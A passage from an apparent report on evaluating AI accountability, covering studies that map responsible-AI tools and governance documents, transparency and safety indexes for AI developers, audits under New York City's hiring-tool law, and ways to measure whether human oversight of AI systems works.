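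Kuehnert and colleagues used a similar statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, and got 0.883 for stages and 0.824 for roles. These scores are high, but they cover only a small subset of the tools, which two of the researchers labelled independently. The researchers then labelled the rest individually and discussed doubtful cases. An overall score can also be high even when coders disagree about a row they rarely use.

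When an item covers several stages, most counts add a full point to the column for each one, so a checklist with one question per stage can get a full point in every column. Splitting the point between columns would prevent this, but it would undervalue a long manual that covers every stage thoroughly.

### Most tools are for developers

Kuehnert and colleagues searched Google Scholar and Scopus, found 1,313 different papers and judged 416 relevant. They kept tools that offered a concrete method, such as code, a questionnaire or a detailed guide, and dropped general advice such as "organizations should consider fairness". This left 226 tools, which they sorted into a grid of six groups of actors by nine stages, which has 54 cells.

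Only 82 of the 226 tools (36.3%) came with any evidence that their makers had checked whether the tools were usable or effective. The number without such evidence must be 144 (226 − 82), which matches the 63.7% printed in the paper, although the paper gives the count as 151. The table converts the shares of validated tools into counts. A tool can address several actors and stages.

| What the tool addresses | Share of validated tools | Number out of 82 |
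|---|---|---|
| Developers | 78.0% | 64 |
| Designers | 53.7% | 44 |
| Organisational leaders | 18.3% | 15 |
| End-users | 11.0% | 9 |
| Impacted communities | 9.8% | 8 |
| Value proposition (whether to use AI at all) | 17.1% | 14 |
| Statistical modelling | 59.8% | 49 |
| Deployment | 23.2% | 19 |
| Monitoring | 26.8% | 22 |

Reclassifying a single tool changes a group's share by 1.2 percentage points, so the difference between end-users and impacted communities is too small to be meaningful. A few misclassifications could not explain the much larger difference between developers (64 tools) and impacted communities (8 tools).

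The search may explain some of the apparent gap. A legal aid leaflet on challenging an automated benefits decision could be very useful to an affected person but is unlikely to appear in Scopus. Kuehnert and colleagues also excluded tools meant for governments, so the lack of a row for regulators in their matrix isn't evidence of a gap.

Kuehnert and colleagues' "deployers" row covers the people who test, audit and integrate a system. A school district or hospital management that decides whether to buy a system and how to run it fits better under "leaders", so the 15 tools for leaders are a better guide to what such organisations have available than those for deployers.

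Some combinations of actor and stage have no validated tools. None helps end-users when an organisation is deciding whether it needs AI, and only one, Microsoft's Community Jury, helps impacted communities at that stage. The few tools for impacted communities are mostly for monitoring. Two of these can reveal a problem only after it has happened. One checks whether a model's training data included a person's texts, and the other is a browser extension that shows who might be targeting its user with political adverts.

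A cell can also be filled by tools with little evidence that they work. Kuehnert and colleagues accept a hypothetical case study as validation. Model Cards appear in five cells of their table of examples, and the validation for them consists of two such case studies. They also cite later research which found that the cards' emphasis on accuracy leads people to overlook other harms. However, they count a tool as unvalidated if its own documentation mentions no check, even if someone else tested it later.

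### Measures taken far from the harm

The measures that researchers use to judge AI systems cluster in a similar way. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures meant to show how well an AI system follows an ethical principle, taken from 257 computing papers. Of these, 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% its output, and only 25.4% how people interact with that output. About nine in ten measures concern fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and the rest are split among seven other principles, including responsibility.

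One measure of the detector's output at Kenwood would be the share of images it wrongly flags. But the students' complaint is that police detained them over an alert that had already been cancelled. A more accurate detector would make such stops rarer without fixing how cancellations reach officers. To measure that step, an evaluator would have to time the messages between Omnilert, the school and the police.

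Rismani and colleagues also found that many measures come with no guidance on what score should lead someone to change the system or stop using it. This weakens accountability, because a forum that receives a fairness score of 0.83 can't judge it without knowing what score would have been unacceptable. Their database search ended with papers from August 2023, so the review can't show whether newer measures, such as those for AI agents, come with better guidance.

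### A language model reads a thousand documents

Laws and guidelines are harder to count than tools because there are so many of them. AGORA, an archive run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collects laws, standards and similar documents that deal directly with AI. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues present it in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* as a way to compare documents that lack a common vocabulary.

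*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to code documents. According to CSET, the researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran it on more than 950 documents. CSET's April 2026 update, also titled *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, covers over 1,000 documents and adds lifecycle stages. For each risk or sector, the model scores a document 1 for no coverage, 2 for a brief mention and 3 for a clear description of measures or obligations.

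Six documents are a small test for a method that is then applied to a thousand. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the research group behind the map, describes its results as indicative and says a systematic validation study is still under way.

Language models can do this kind of labelling well. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, GPT-5.2 labelled passages from company documents and people independently coded a random sample. On whether a passage acknowledged any risk, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a human, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between two humans. The low agreement between humans suggests that the question was ambiguous. These figures don't apply to the AGORA map, which used another model and different categories, but the same kind of check would show how far to trust it.

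The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* treats developers and deployers as targets of governance and finds that they receive almost identical attention. The Initiative warns, however, that the model it used to assess documents tends to overstate coverage when they use the language of governance. The model also misapplied the category "governance failure", the risk that oversight itself fails, so badly that the Initiative said nobody should rely on that category's high score.

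The similar counts for developers and deployers also don't necessarily mean that governments see the two as having comparable responsibility, although the initiative interprets them that way. A bill that addresses "developers and deployers" adds one to each count, even if it gives developers twenty duties and deployers two.

### Rules for deployment, tools for development

The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that documents mention risks most often at the deployment and the operation and monitoring stages of the lifecycle, and less often at data collection and processing. Kuehnert and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since few of their validated tools address deployment or monitoring.

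Both findings can be right because one concerns rules and the other concerns tools. Legislators respond mainly to what AI does to people, and most of that happens after a system is in use. Researchers who publish tools work with data and models, which they can usually study without persuading a hospital or school to take part.

Some of the contrast may come from how the documents were labeled. According to learnbydoingwithsteven's summary of the April 2026 update, the language model used in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* does not reliably distinguish deployment from operation and monitoring, and applies both labels too widely. Correcting this would lower the counts for the stages that now look best covered. A second-hand summary is weak evidence, but anyone can check the claim by reading a sample of the documents the model assigned to those stages.

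If the contrast holds up under that test, the two matrices together suggest that under the rules organisations are expected to manage AI systems in use, but few validated tools help them do so. A hospital checking a sepsis alert on its own patients can choose from 22 validated tools that deal with monitoring, compared with 49 for statistical modelling, and many of those 22 may suit engineers better than hospital managers.

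### Comparing attention with vulnerability

Low coverage is only worrying where people need protection. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared the coverage of 14 economic sectors with ratings from 272 experts, who judged how vulnerable each sector was to 24 kinds of AI risk. It measured coverage using the AGORA classifications for 684 US federal documents.

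Breadth is the share of documents that mention a sector, and depth is the share of those documents that score 3. National security appears in 415 of the 684 documents (61%), and 282 of those (68%) describe measures in detail. Finance and insurance appears in 93 (14%), and 36 of those (39%) go into detail. Risks from several AI agents interacting appear in nine documents, only one of which gives any detail.

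To calculate a gap, Hung and colleagues convert the experts' rating of a sector's vulnerability to a risk from a scale of 1 to 5 to a scale of 0 to 1, and subtract the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. For example, experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, a 5, which becomes (5 − 1) ÷ 4 = 1. Only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. To get one score per sector, they square its 24 gaps, average the squares and take the square root. Finance has the largest score.

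A second version of the score also accounts for depth by replacing the share of documents with the square root of that share multiplied by an adjusted figure for depth. A sector therefore scores well only if both are high. Under this version, finance and health care have the largest gaps.

These scores can rank sectors, but they can't show how large a gap is. Finance could reach zero on fraud only if every federal document about fraud mentioned finance, including those about fake election calls. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that most gaps are positive by construction. Because of the squaring, a sector that gets more attention than its vulnerability warrants also receives a higher score.

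A more serious problem with the conclusion about finance and health care is that AGORA typically leaves out general laws that apply to AI without being about it, and both sectors have many of them. The omission affects other areas too, such as hiring. The lawsuit against Workday relies on discrimination law that applies to employers whether or not they use AI, so a matrix built from AGORA could show little protection for job applicants even if the lawsuit succeeded. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that their scores measure documentary attention, not a failure of regulation.

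The list of well-covered risks also needs careful interpretation. Governance failure ranks second, with 267 documents, but the model had previously misread this category. Under the current scoring instructions, the model should count a document only if it explains how oversight might fail. Checking whether that change worked would require reading a sample of the 267.

### From a mention to a duty

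Most documents in AGORA come from the United States, and many never became law. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that, of the documents the model classified as "hard law" (legally binding in form), 43% had been enacted, 46% were defunct and the rest were proposals. At that rate, a cell with seven such documents would contain about three enacted laws. A failed bill in Congress also counts the same as the EU's AI Act, which applies in 27 countries.

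In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) counted individual provisions in jurisdictions outside the United States. Their "middle powers" include the EU and other jurisdictions that matter as markets or rule-makers but host no developer of the most capable models. They also recorded each confirmed absence, so an empty cell means they looked for a provision and found none.

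The comparison covers twenty jurisdictions and four areas: assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting incidents. The coverage rate depends heavily on how much a jurisdiction must do to count as covered. Sixteen jurisdictions (80%) have provisions in at least three areas, eleven (55%) have them in all four, and five (25%) have more than one provision in every area. Only the EU (5%) imposes a binding duty on companies to evaluate the models they develop.

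Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Duties tend to fall on deployers, buyers, online platforms and firms that a regulator already supervises. Another reason deployment is so prominent in the rules is that a government can regulate a local bank that uses a model much more easily than the foreign company that built it. But enforcement often has to wait for a harm, because the prohibitions target what someone does with a system almost four times as often as what the system is able to do.

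### From a duty to enforcement

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scores 21 laws, frameworks and company policies on 29 kinds of risk. A document gets 0 if it does not mention a risk, 1 if it mentions it, 2 if it includes measures against it and 3 if it also provides for enforcement. The average score is 0.64.

That average is low largely because it scores every document on all 29 risks, including those the document was never meant to cover. A strict law about one risk would score 3 ÷ 29, or about 0.1. Ten such laws, each about a different risk, could protect people well from all ten and still average 0.1. Taking the best score for each risk among the documents that apply in one country would be more informative.

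The scale is better at separating pledges from enforceable rules. No voluntary framework scored 3 on any risk, and the top scores came almost entirely from the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* adds that even a 3 reflects a rule's intent, not whether it works. For example, the AI Act earned top scores partly because of its conformity assessments, but a company that sells a CV sorter in March 2027 will not yet have to carry one out.

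Enforcement also needs a body with the power to act. Schwab and colleagues found that almost all the AI evaluation bodies in their sample lack the authority to act on their results. A matrix would record evaluation as covered in those places, even though a developer could still release a model after a bad report.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) comes closest to measuring accountability as Bovens defines it. It rates how well each arrangement provides information, debate and consequences, on a scale from strong to failing.

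| Arrangement | Accountability | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Strong | Public summaries of decisions, expert committees and the power to recall a device |
| International nuclear inspections, included as a model for AI | Strong | Inspectors can measure physical evidence and a board can refer breaches to the UN Security Council |
| UK AI Security Institute | Adequate | Published evaluations and questions from Parliament, but access depends on developers |
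| EU AI Act | Strained | Heavy reliance on companies assessing themselves, and slow appointment of national authorities |
| Risk scores in US criminal sentencing | Strained | Trade secrets, and no regular forum where the vendor must explain errors |
| Voluntary commitments by leading AI developers | Failing | Companies report on themselves and no outside body can impose consequences |

These are one person's judgements, and Rost says another analyst could reasonably disagree about borderline cases. Rost looks for "demonstrated enforcement", a stricter requirement than Bovens's, which is only that consequences be possible. A new regulator could have all the powers it needs and still lose marks because it has not yet had to use them. The AI Act's rating on this test could improve if the Commission investigates OpenAI and Anthropic as planned.

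The rating for the UK institute is harder to interpret. Its published reports and appearances before Parliament show that the institute answers for its own work, but it can't force developers to hand over a model or delay a release. In the row for voluntary commitments, Rost rates the developers instead. If Rost had asked in both rows whether developers must answer to somebody, the institute would probably have scored lower than "adequate". Evaluators should therefore write down the actor and the forum for each rating before comparing them.

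## Checking disclosure and audits against practice

Laws, contracts and pledges set out what an actor should disclose. An evaluator can test whether it does so in five steps.

1. List the items the actor owes, and note whether each one comes from a law, a contract, the actor's own promise or only the evaluator's idea of good practice.
2. Search for each item, and record where and when.
3. Score each item by a written rule, with two people scoring separately.
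4. Send the actor the draft scores and let it reply.
5. Repeat the search later with the same items.

The note in step 1 matters because leaving out an item is illegal only if a law requires that item. Most items in the three indexes below are voluntary, so a low score usually means that outsiders lack information, not that a company broke a rule.

A published disclosure can also be false. Suppose a school district's website says parents can ask for a review of any gun alert involving their child. An evaluator who finds that sentence can mark the disclosure as made, but would learn more by following a few parents' requests and noting how long the district takes to reply and whether it gives reasons.

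### A hundred questions for model developers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no items. Of the items, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover what happens once people are using it. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources.

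Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 89.4% of them. If both awarded about 31% of the points, chance alone would produce 57% agreement, so Cohen's kappa would be about 0.75, which is good agreement. Companies then had a week to send a first reply, and many followed it up with long email exchanges and meetings. But their responses changed the results a lot, raising the average score by 9.7 points, from about 31 to 41.

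Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, against 25 for the rest. Some of that difference comes from cooperation, because a company can report things that nobody outside could have found. Wan and colleagues checked this with six items that depend on something public, such as released model weights. On these, the companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 and the others 3.5, a smaller gap. A low score for a company that didn't write its own report is therefore hard to compare with a score for one that did.

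IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies did well on acceptable use policies, which state what customers may do with a model (69% of the available points), but badly on data about actual use (25%) and on impact (29%). No company gave detailed figures for how much people use its main model, and without them nobody can turn a count of harms into a rate.

The seven impact items cover which products use the model, how many users those products have, who the largest business and government customers are, and whether the company has assessed the model's benefits. None covers how many people the model has harmed, so a company could get full marks for impact without mentioning any harm. The closest items are about whether the developer discloses security and misuse incidents. They fall under monitoring, where companies averaged 43%.

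The index can also award a point to a developer that says it lacks some information and names the party that has it. This seems fair, since IBM and Writer sell mainly to businesses and say they don't learn much about how those businesses use their models. But a developer can then raise its score by admitting what it doesn't know, and an evaluator tracing a harm would still have to get the missing information from the deployer.

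The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two averages are hard to compare because 55 of the 100 items were new, only nine were unchanged, and some of the companies were different. Items that stayed the same give better evidence of a decline. For example, OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. This is why step 5 calls for comparing the same items.

### What the makers of AI agents document

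In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked at products instead of companies. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025. Eight of the 45 concern safety and evaluation, and they found no public information for 135 of those 240 entries (56%). The share of missing entries was highest for agents that businesses build into their own workflows (66%) and lowest for chat products (44%).

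Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card, a report on how the developer tested that agent: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers published no results from internal safety tests for 25 agents, and no information was available about outside testing for 23. Many developers rely on documents about the underlying model, but these can't show what happens once the model has tools, a memory and access to a customer's email.

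The index labels a confirmed absence "none" and distinguishes it from "none found". This distinction is worth copying because a company may have run tests without publishing the results. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

Finding out who is answerable for an agent is harder. The index records each agent's developer, governance documents and means of contact, but knowing the developer isn't enough to establish who is answerable for a particular harm. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets a business assemble an agent from templates. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the business can't inspect the underlying OpenAI model. Staufer and colleagues conclude that in arrangements like this no single organisation bears clear responsibility.

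People affected by an agent may not even learn its name. For 21 of the 30 agents, no documentation says that the agent identifies itself as AI by default, and platforms for businesses generally leave that to the customer. Six agents present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where they came from. A similar signature could have helped when the matplotlib maintainer was trying to find out who was behind the OpenClaw agent.

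### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead of yes-or-no items. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best and could weight the indicators within each domain as they liked. The overall grade is the average of the six domain grades.

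Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. The institute says it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true.

The panel also noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. An evaluator who had recorded those pledges a year earlier and not rechecked them would now be wrong about all four companies.

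Some indicators depend on the institute's own views. One of the ten under "information sharing" is whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could disclose fully and still lose marks for disagreeing with the statement.

### Why the indexes disagree

| Company | Transparency Index 2025 (out of 100) | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 (out of 4.3) |
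|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Not graded |
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 (C+) |
| Google | 41 | 2.01 (C) |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 (C) |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 (F) |
| Meta | 31 | 1.32 (D+) |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.87 (D-) |
| Mistral | 18 | 0.33 (F) |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 (F) |

The two rankings mostly agree at the top and differ most on DeepSeek, which is slightly ahead of Meta in one and far behind it in the other. DeepSeek releases its model weights and describes how it built the model, both of which earn points on the Transparency Index. It has published no safety framework, which greatly lowers its rating from the institute's panel. DeepSeek scored zero on the Transparency Index's monitoring items.

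IBM has the best score in one column and no score in the other because the institute mainly grades companies with the most capable models. In the AI Agent Index, Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight safety fields, but its developer, Anthropic, disclosed none of the Transparency Index's nine items on the computing power used to build its model.

The Transparency Index assessed the models that companies considered their flagships in May 2025, and most of these companies have since released newer ones. Anyone who cites a score should include the model and the date.

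All three indexes have a category with "accountability" in its name, but the categories cover different things. The Transparency Index checks for an oversight body, a whistleblower policy and commitments to governments. The institute looks at company structure and, in three of its four indicators, whistleblowing. The Agent Index records who the developer is and how to reach it. None of them tests whether a harmed person who complains gets an answer, so a good score in any of these categories is only weak evidence that the relation Bovens describes between actor and forum exists.

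### New York's audits of hiring tools

An independent audit should be stronger evidence than a company's own report. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is a good test of this because it requires both an audit and its publication. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website before using the tool, and penalties start at $500 for a first violation. The employer must also notify candidates.

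The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law doesn't require the employer to do anything about a low ratio. The law also leaves open what the auditor should examine. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an audit may cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. The two kinds of audit can produce different results, for example if recruiters ignore the tool's scores for some candidates.

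Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested compliance in *Null Compliance* (2024) by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Each of the other 373 employers, which had no posted audit, might be breaking the law, might use no such tool, or might have decided that its recruiters rely on the tool too little for the law to apply. Outsiders can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because finding no audit doesn't show a breach.

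The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers the law covered, which nobody knows.

| Assumption | Employers covered | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every employer used a covered tool | 391 | 18 (4.6%) | 13 (3.3%) |
| One in ten did | 39 | 18 (46%) | 13 (33%) |

If only the 18 employers with audits were covered, compliance with the duty to publish would be 100%. The study is therefore consistent with both almost no compliance and full compliance. Checking another thousand employers in the same way wouldn't help, because it still wouldn't show how many of them were covered.

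Employers' discretion also affects what the published audits can show. Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. That could mean the tools are fair, or that employers with worse results stopped using the tool or decided the law didn't cover it. Averaging the published ratios would tell a job applicant little about tools without published audits.

An evaluator could narrow the range by asking hiring software vendors how many customers they have in the city, or by surveying recruiters anonymously. It would work better to change the law so that every employer above a certain size had to file a statement saying whether it uses such a tool. Failing to file would then itself be a breach. Some employers would lie, but false statements are easier to punish than silence.

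### Checking the city's enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of its enforcement. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that among 32 companies, the department had found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found 17 potential cases it had missed.

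Both figures come from reviews of company practice, so the difference between them reflects the reviewers more than the employers. If each of the 17 potential breaches involved a different company, the auditors saw possible problems at 53% of companies, compared with 3% for the department. But some companies may account for more than one, and nobody had established that any of the 17 was an actual breach. The sample is also too small to estimate a citywide rate.

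DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's complaint handling and inaccurate reviews. In the comptroller's press release, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the auditors say that the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. The students had the same problem, although a regulator, unlike a student, can ask an employer for information. Nondisclosure also undermines a system that relies on complaints, because applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain.

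Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to most of the recommendations. A later check should count how many employers the department investigates without waiting for a complaint, because a few easy cases could be enough to raise penalties.

The city has a similar problem with its own software. City & State (2026) reports that New York relies on its agencies to say which AI tools they use. When the comptroller criticized the city, a spokesperson pointed out that the latest annual list contained a record number of tools. That could mean agencies are reporting more honestly or using more AI, and the list can't show how many tools are missing.

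### The records behind a full account

Indexes and audits mostly examine what an organisation says about a system in general, but a harmed person needs an account of one particular output. In *LAAF* (Layered Accountability Architecture Framework), Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on large language models and sorted the necessary records into four layers.

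| Layer | Records | Who answers for them |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its origins | Model card, training-data record, exact version, disclosures about serious risks | The model's developer and anyone who fine-tuned it |
| The application | The documents it retrieved, its uncertainty score, its safety filters, its rules for declining to answer | The application developer and the deployer |
| Human review | Who reviewed the output, what they changed and why, when they had to escalate | The deployer and the professional who used the output |
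| Governance and redress | Named roles, committee minutes, audits, incident records, complaints and what changed afterwards | The deployer |

Suppose a doctor asks an application to summarise a patient's options for blood-thinning drugs, then deletes one unsupported sentence from the summary. A full account would include the model version, the guidelines the application retrieved, the passage behind each claim, and the deletion with the doctor's reason for it. If the same kind of error recurred, the account would also record who noticed and what the hospital changed.

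Most organisations could produce only part of this. Chaturvedi and colleagues find that model cards are well established, but that there is no standard format for recording how an individual output was produced. A model card describes the model as released, but the application may now use new prompts, documents or fine-tuning. The researchers think accountability most often breaks down between the application and the model, because a deployer has no authority over the model's developer. The deployer can only choose another model, negotiate better terms or rely on regulation.

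An evaluator can test a deployer against the table by choosing twenty past outputs at random and asking the deployer to reconstruct each one. If the deployer can identify the model version for all twenty but the retrieved documents for only six, the gap is in the application layer. The evaluator should choose the outputs, because a deployer would probably pick the ones with complete files.

LAAF summarises the literature, and nobody has yet validated it in use. It also assumes that a person reads each output before it takes effect. An agent may act before anyone looks, for example by sending money, so its records would have to cover every action, and someone would have to set limits on those actions beforehand.

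### Do disclosure scores reward paperwork?

Critics can argue, with a lot of evidence, that disclosure scores measure how well a company fills in forms. Emails and meetings with the researchers raised the average Transparency Index score by almost ten points without making any models safer. In New York, an employer can publish an audit with a very poor impact ratio, keep using the tool and still satisfy Local Law 144. The Future of Life Institute itself concludes that companies' stated commitments are an unreliable guide to their conduct. Chaturvedi and colleagues call documentation the cheapest mechanism and the easiest to mistake for accountability.

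Disclosure scores can also do harm if companies move staff from fixing problems to describing them. A small firm with a safe product and no compliance department could easily score below a large firm with a dangerous product and a good policy team.

No forum can start work without information. Enforcement of Local Law 144 supports this, since the department struggled most where employers had disclosed nothing. Courts can force a company to hand over records, but only after somebody sues, and people don't sue over a tool they have never heard of. The most valuable disclosures for this purpose are basic, such as whether a system is in use, who runs it and where to complain.

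Scoring companies can also lead them to disclose information they would otherwise keep private. By the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their model weights from theft had published nothing about how they did so. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 Transparency Index now disclose their measures, and Wan and colleagues say the index led some of them to do so. The two groups of companies aren't the same, so the figures don't measure the size of the index's effect.

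The reply is a convincing defence of disclosure, but not of treating a disclosure score as a measure of accountability. In Bovens's terms, the score covers only the information an actor supplies, and there may be no one who can question a company with 95 points. A very low score is more useful, because a regulator or journalist can use it to decide where to start asking questions. Evaluators can make high scores more informative by giving more weight to the items a harmed person would need, and by checking a random sample of claims against logs, complaints or the experience of people who tried to use the advertised procedure.

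## Testing whether human oversight works

Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and can override or stop it. An evaluator can check a claim of human oversight against logs. Kenwood had plenty of human oversight, yet police still detained the students over a cancelled alert. The presence of reviewers therefore shows little about whether oversight works.

### From Article 14 to something observable

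The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the AI Act's rule on human oversight. A provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets its overseers understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The European Commission's Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Like the other high-risk rules, these duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, so for now they are more useful as a checklist than as a basis for showing that anyone broke the law.

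Companies could satisfy a careless evaluator with paperwork. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests do not easily fit a requirement for *effective* oversight. For each part of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, evaluators need an observation that could show that oversight is not working.

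| What overseers must be able to do | What to observe | What not to accept instead |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system and notice malfunctions | The share of planted faults that they report, and how quickly | Attendance at a training course |
| Stay aware of automation bias | How often they abandon a correct judgement after seeing a wrong output | A signed statement that they know about the bias |
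| Interpret the output | Whether they can say how many of 100 alerts are usually false | An explanation on the screen |
| Override it | Errors caught, correct outputs wrongly reversed, and time per case | The override rate alone |
| Stop it | Minutes from the decision to stop until the system halts safely | A stop button in the manual |

The requirement on automation bias is the hardest to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the Act requires providers to make overseers aware of the bias, although the system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause the bias. A reviewer with 30 seconds per case may understand automation bias and still have no time to do anything except accept the output.

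### One reviewer and 1,000 decisions

Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 applications for housing benefit in a month and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer checks them all, corrects 15 of the wrong decisions and mistakenly reverses 20 of the right ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | (15 + 20) ÷ 1,000 | 3.5% |
| Errors caught | 15 ÷ 50 | 30% |
| False overrides | 20 ÷ 950 | 2.1% |
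| Overrides that were correct | 15 ÷ 35 | 43% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 35 missed + 20 new | 55, up from 50 |

The reviewer has made the decisions slightly less accurate, but the override rate doesn't show this. The rate would be 3.5% whether all 35 overrides were correct, leaving 15 wrong decisions, or all were mistakes, leaving 85. A change in the rate is just as ambiguous, since a fall to 1% could mean the system has improved or the reviewer has stopped reading the files.

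More errors don't always mean more harm, though. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. Suppose all 50 of the system's errors were wrongful refusals, while the reviewer's 20 mistakes gave money to people who weren't entitled to it. If a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful payment, total harm falls from 150 units (50 × 3) to 125 (35 × 3 + 20), so the reviewer is worth having. The weights are a value judgement, so an evaluator should write them down before seeing the results.

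Time per case helps to interpret these figures. If the reviewer reviewed the 1,000 applications in ten hours, each took an average of 36 seconds, which is too little to read a long file. But a long average time doesn't prove that the reviewer was careful, because files may have been left open while the reviewer did something else.

The override log records only disagreements, so it can't supply most of the numbers in the table. Finding the 35 missed errors requires knowing which decisions were wrong. One way to find out is to have independent experts decide a random sample again without seeing the system's output or the reviewer's choice. Another is to plant cases with known errors among the real ones, although planting too many would make reviewers more alert than usual.

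The planted cases should include problems the system failed to flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. With the sepsis model at Michigan, a test that used only false alarms would have left out the sepsis cases that triggered no alert.

Small tests also give imprecise estimates. If a reviewer catches 15 of 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 19% to 44%. This is enough to show that the reviewer misses most errors, but not that a colleague who caught 18 is better at finding them.

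For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer independently catches 30% of false matches, 49% get past both (0.7 × 0.7), compared with 70% for one reviewer. If the second reviewer can see the first one's answer and usually agrees, the figure will be closer to 70%. An evaluator should therefore check whether the two work separately. The Act lets EU or national law waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

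### How much of the decision is the reviewer's?

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to a decision made jointly with a machine. If the machine's output is enough to predict the final decision, the person has contributed nothing. For a system that classifies cases and leaves the final decision to a person, the person's share is

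**share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)**

Here Y is the system's output and Z is the final decision. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, calculated as −Σ p log₂ p over the possible results. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a foregone conclusion has 0. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the final decision before anyone sees the output, while H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The top line also equals H(Z, Y) − H(Y), where H(Z, Y) is the uncertainty about both together. (In a later paper, the formula has a misprint that subtracts the wrong entropy.)

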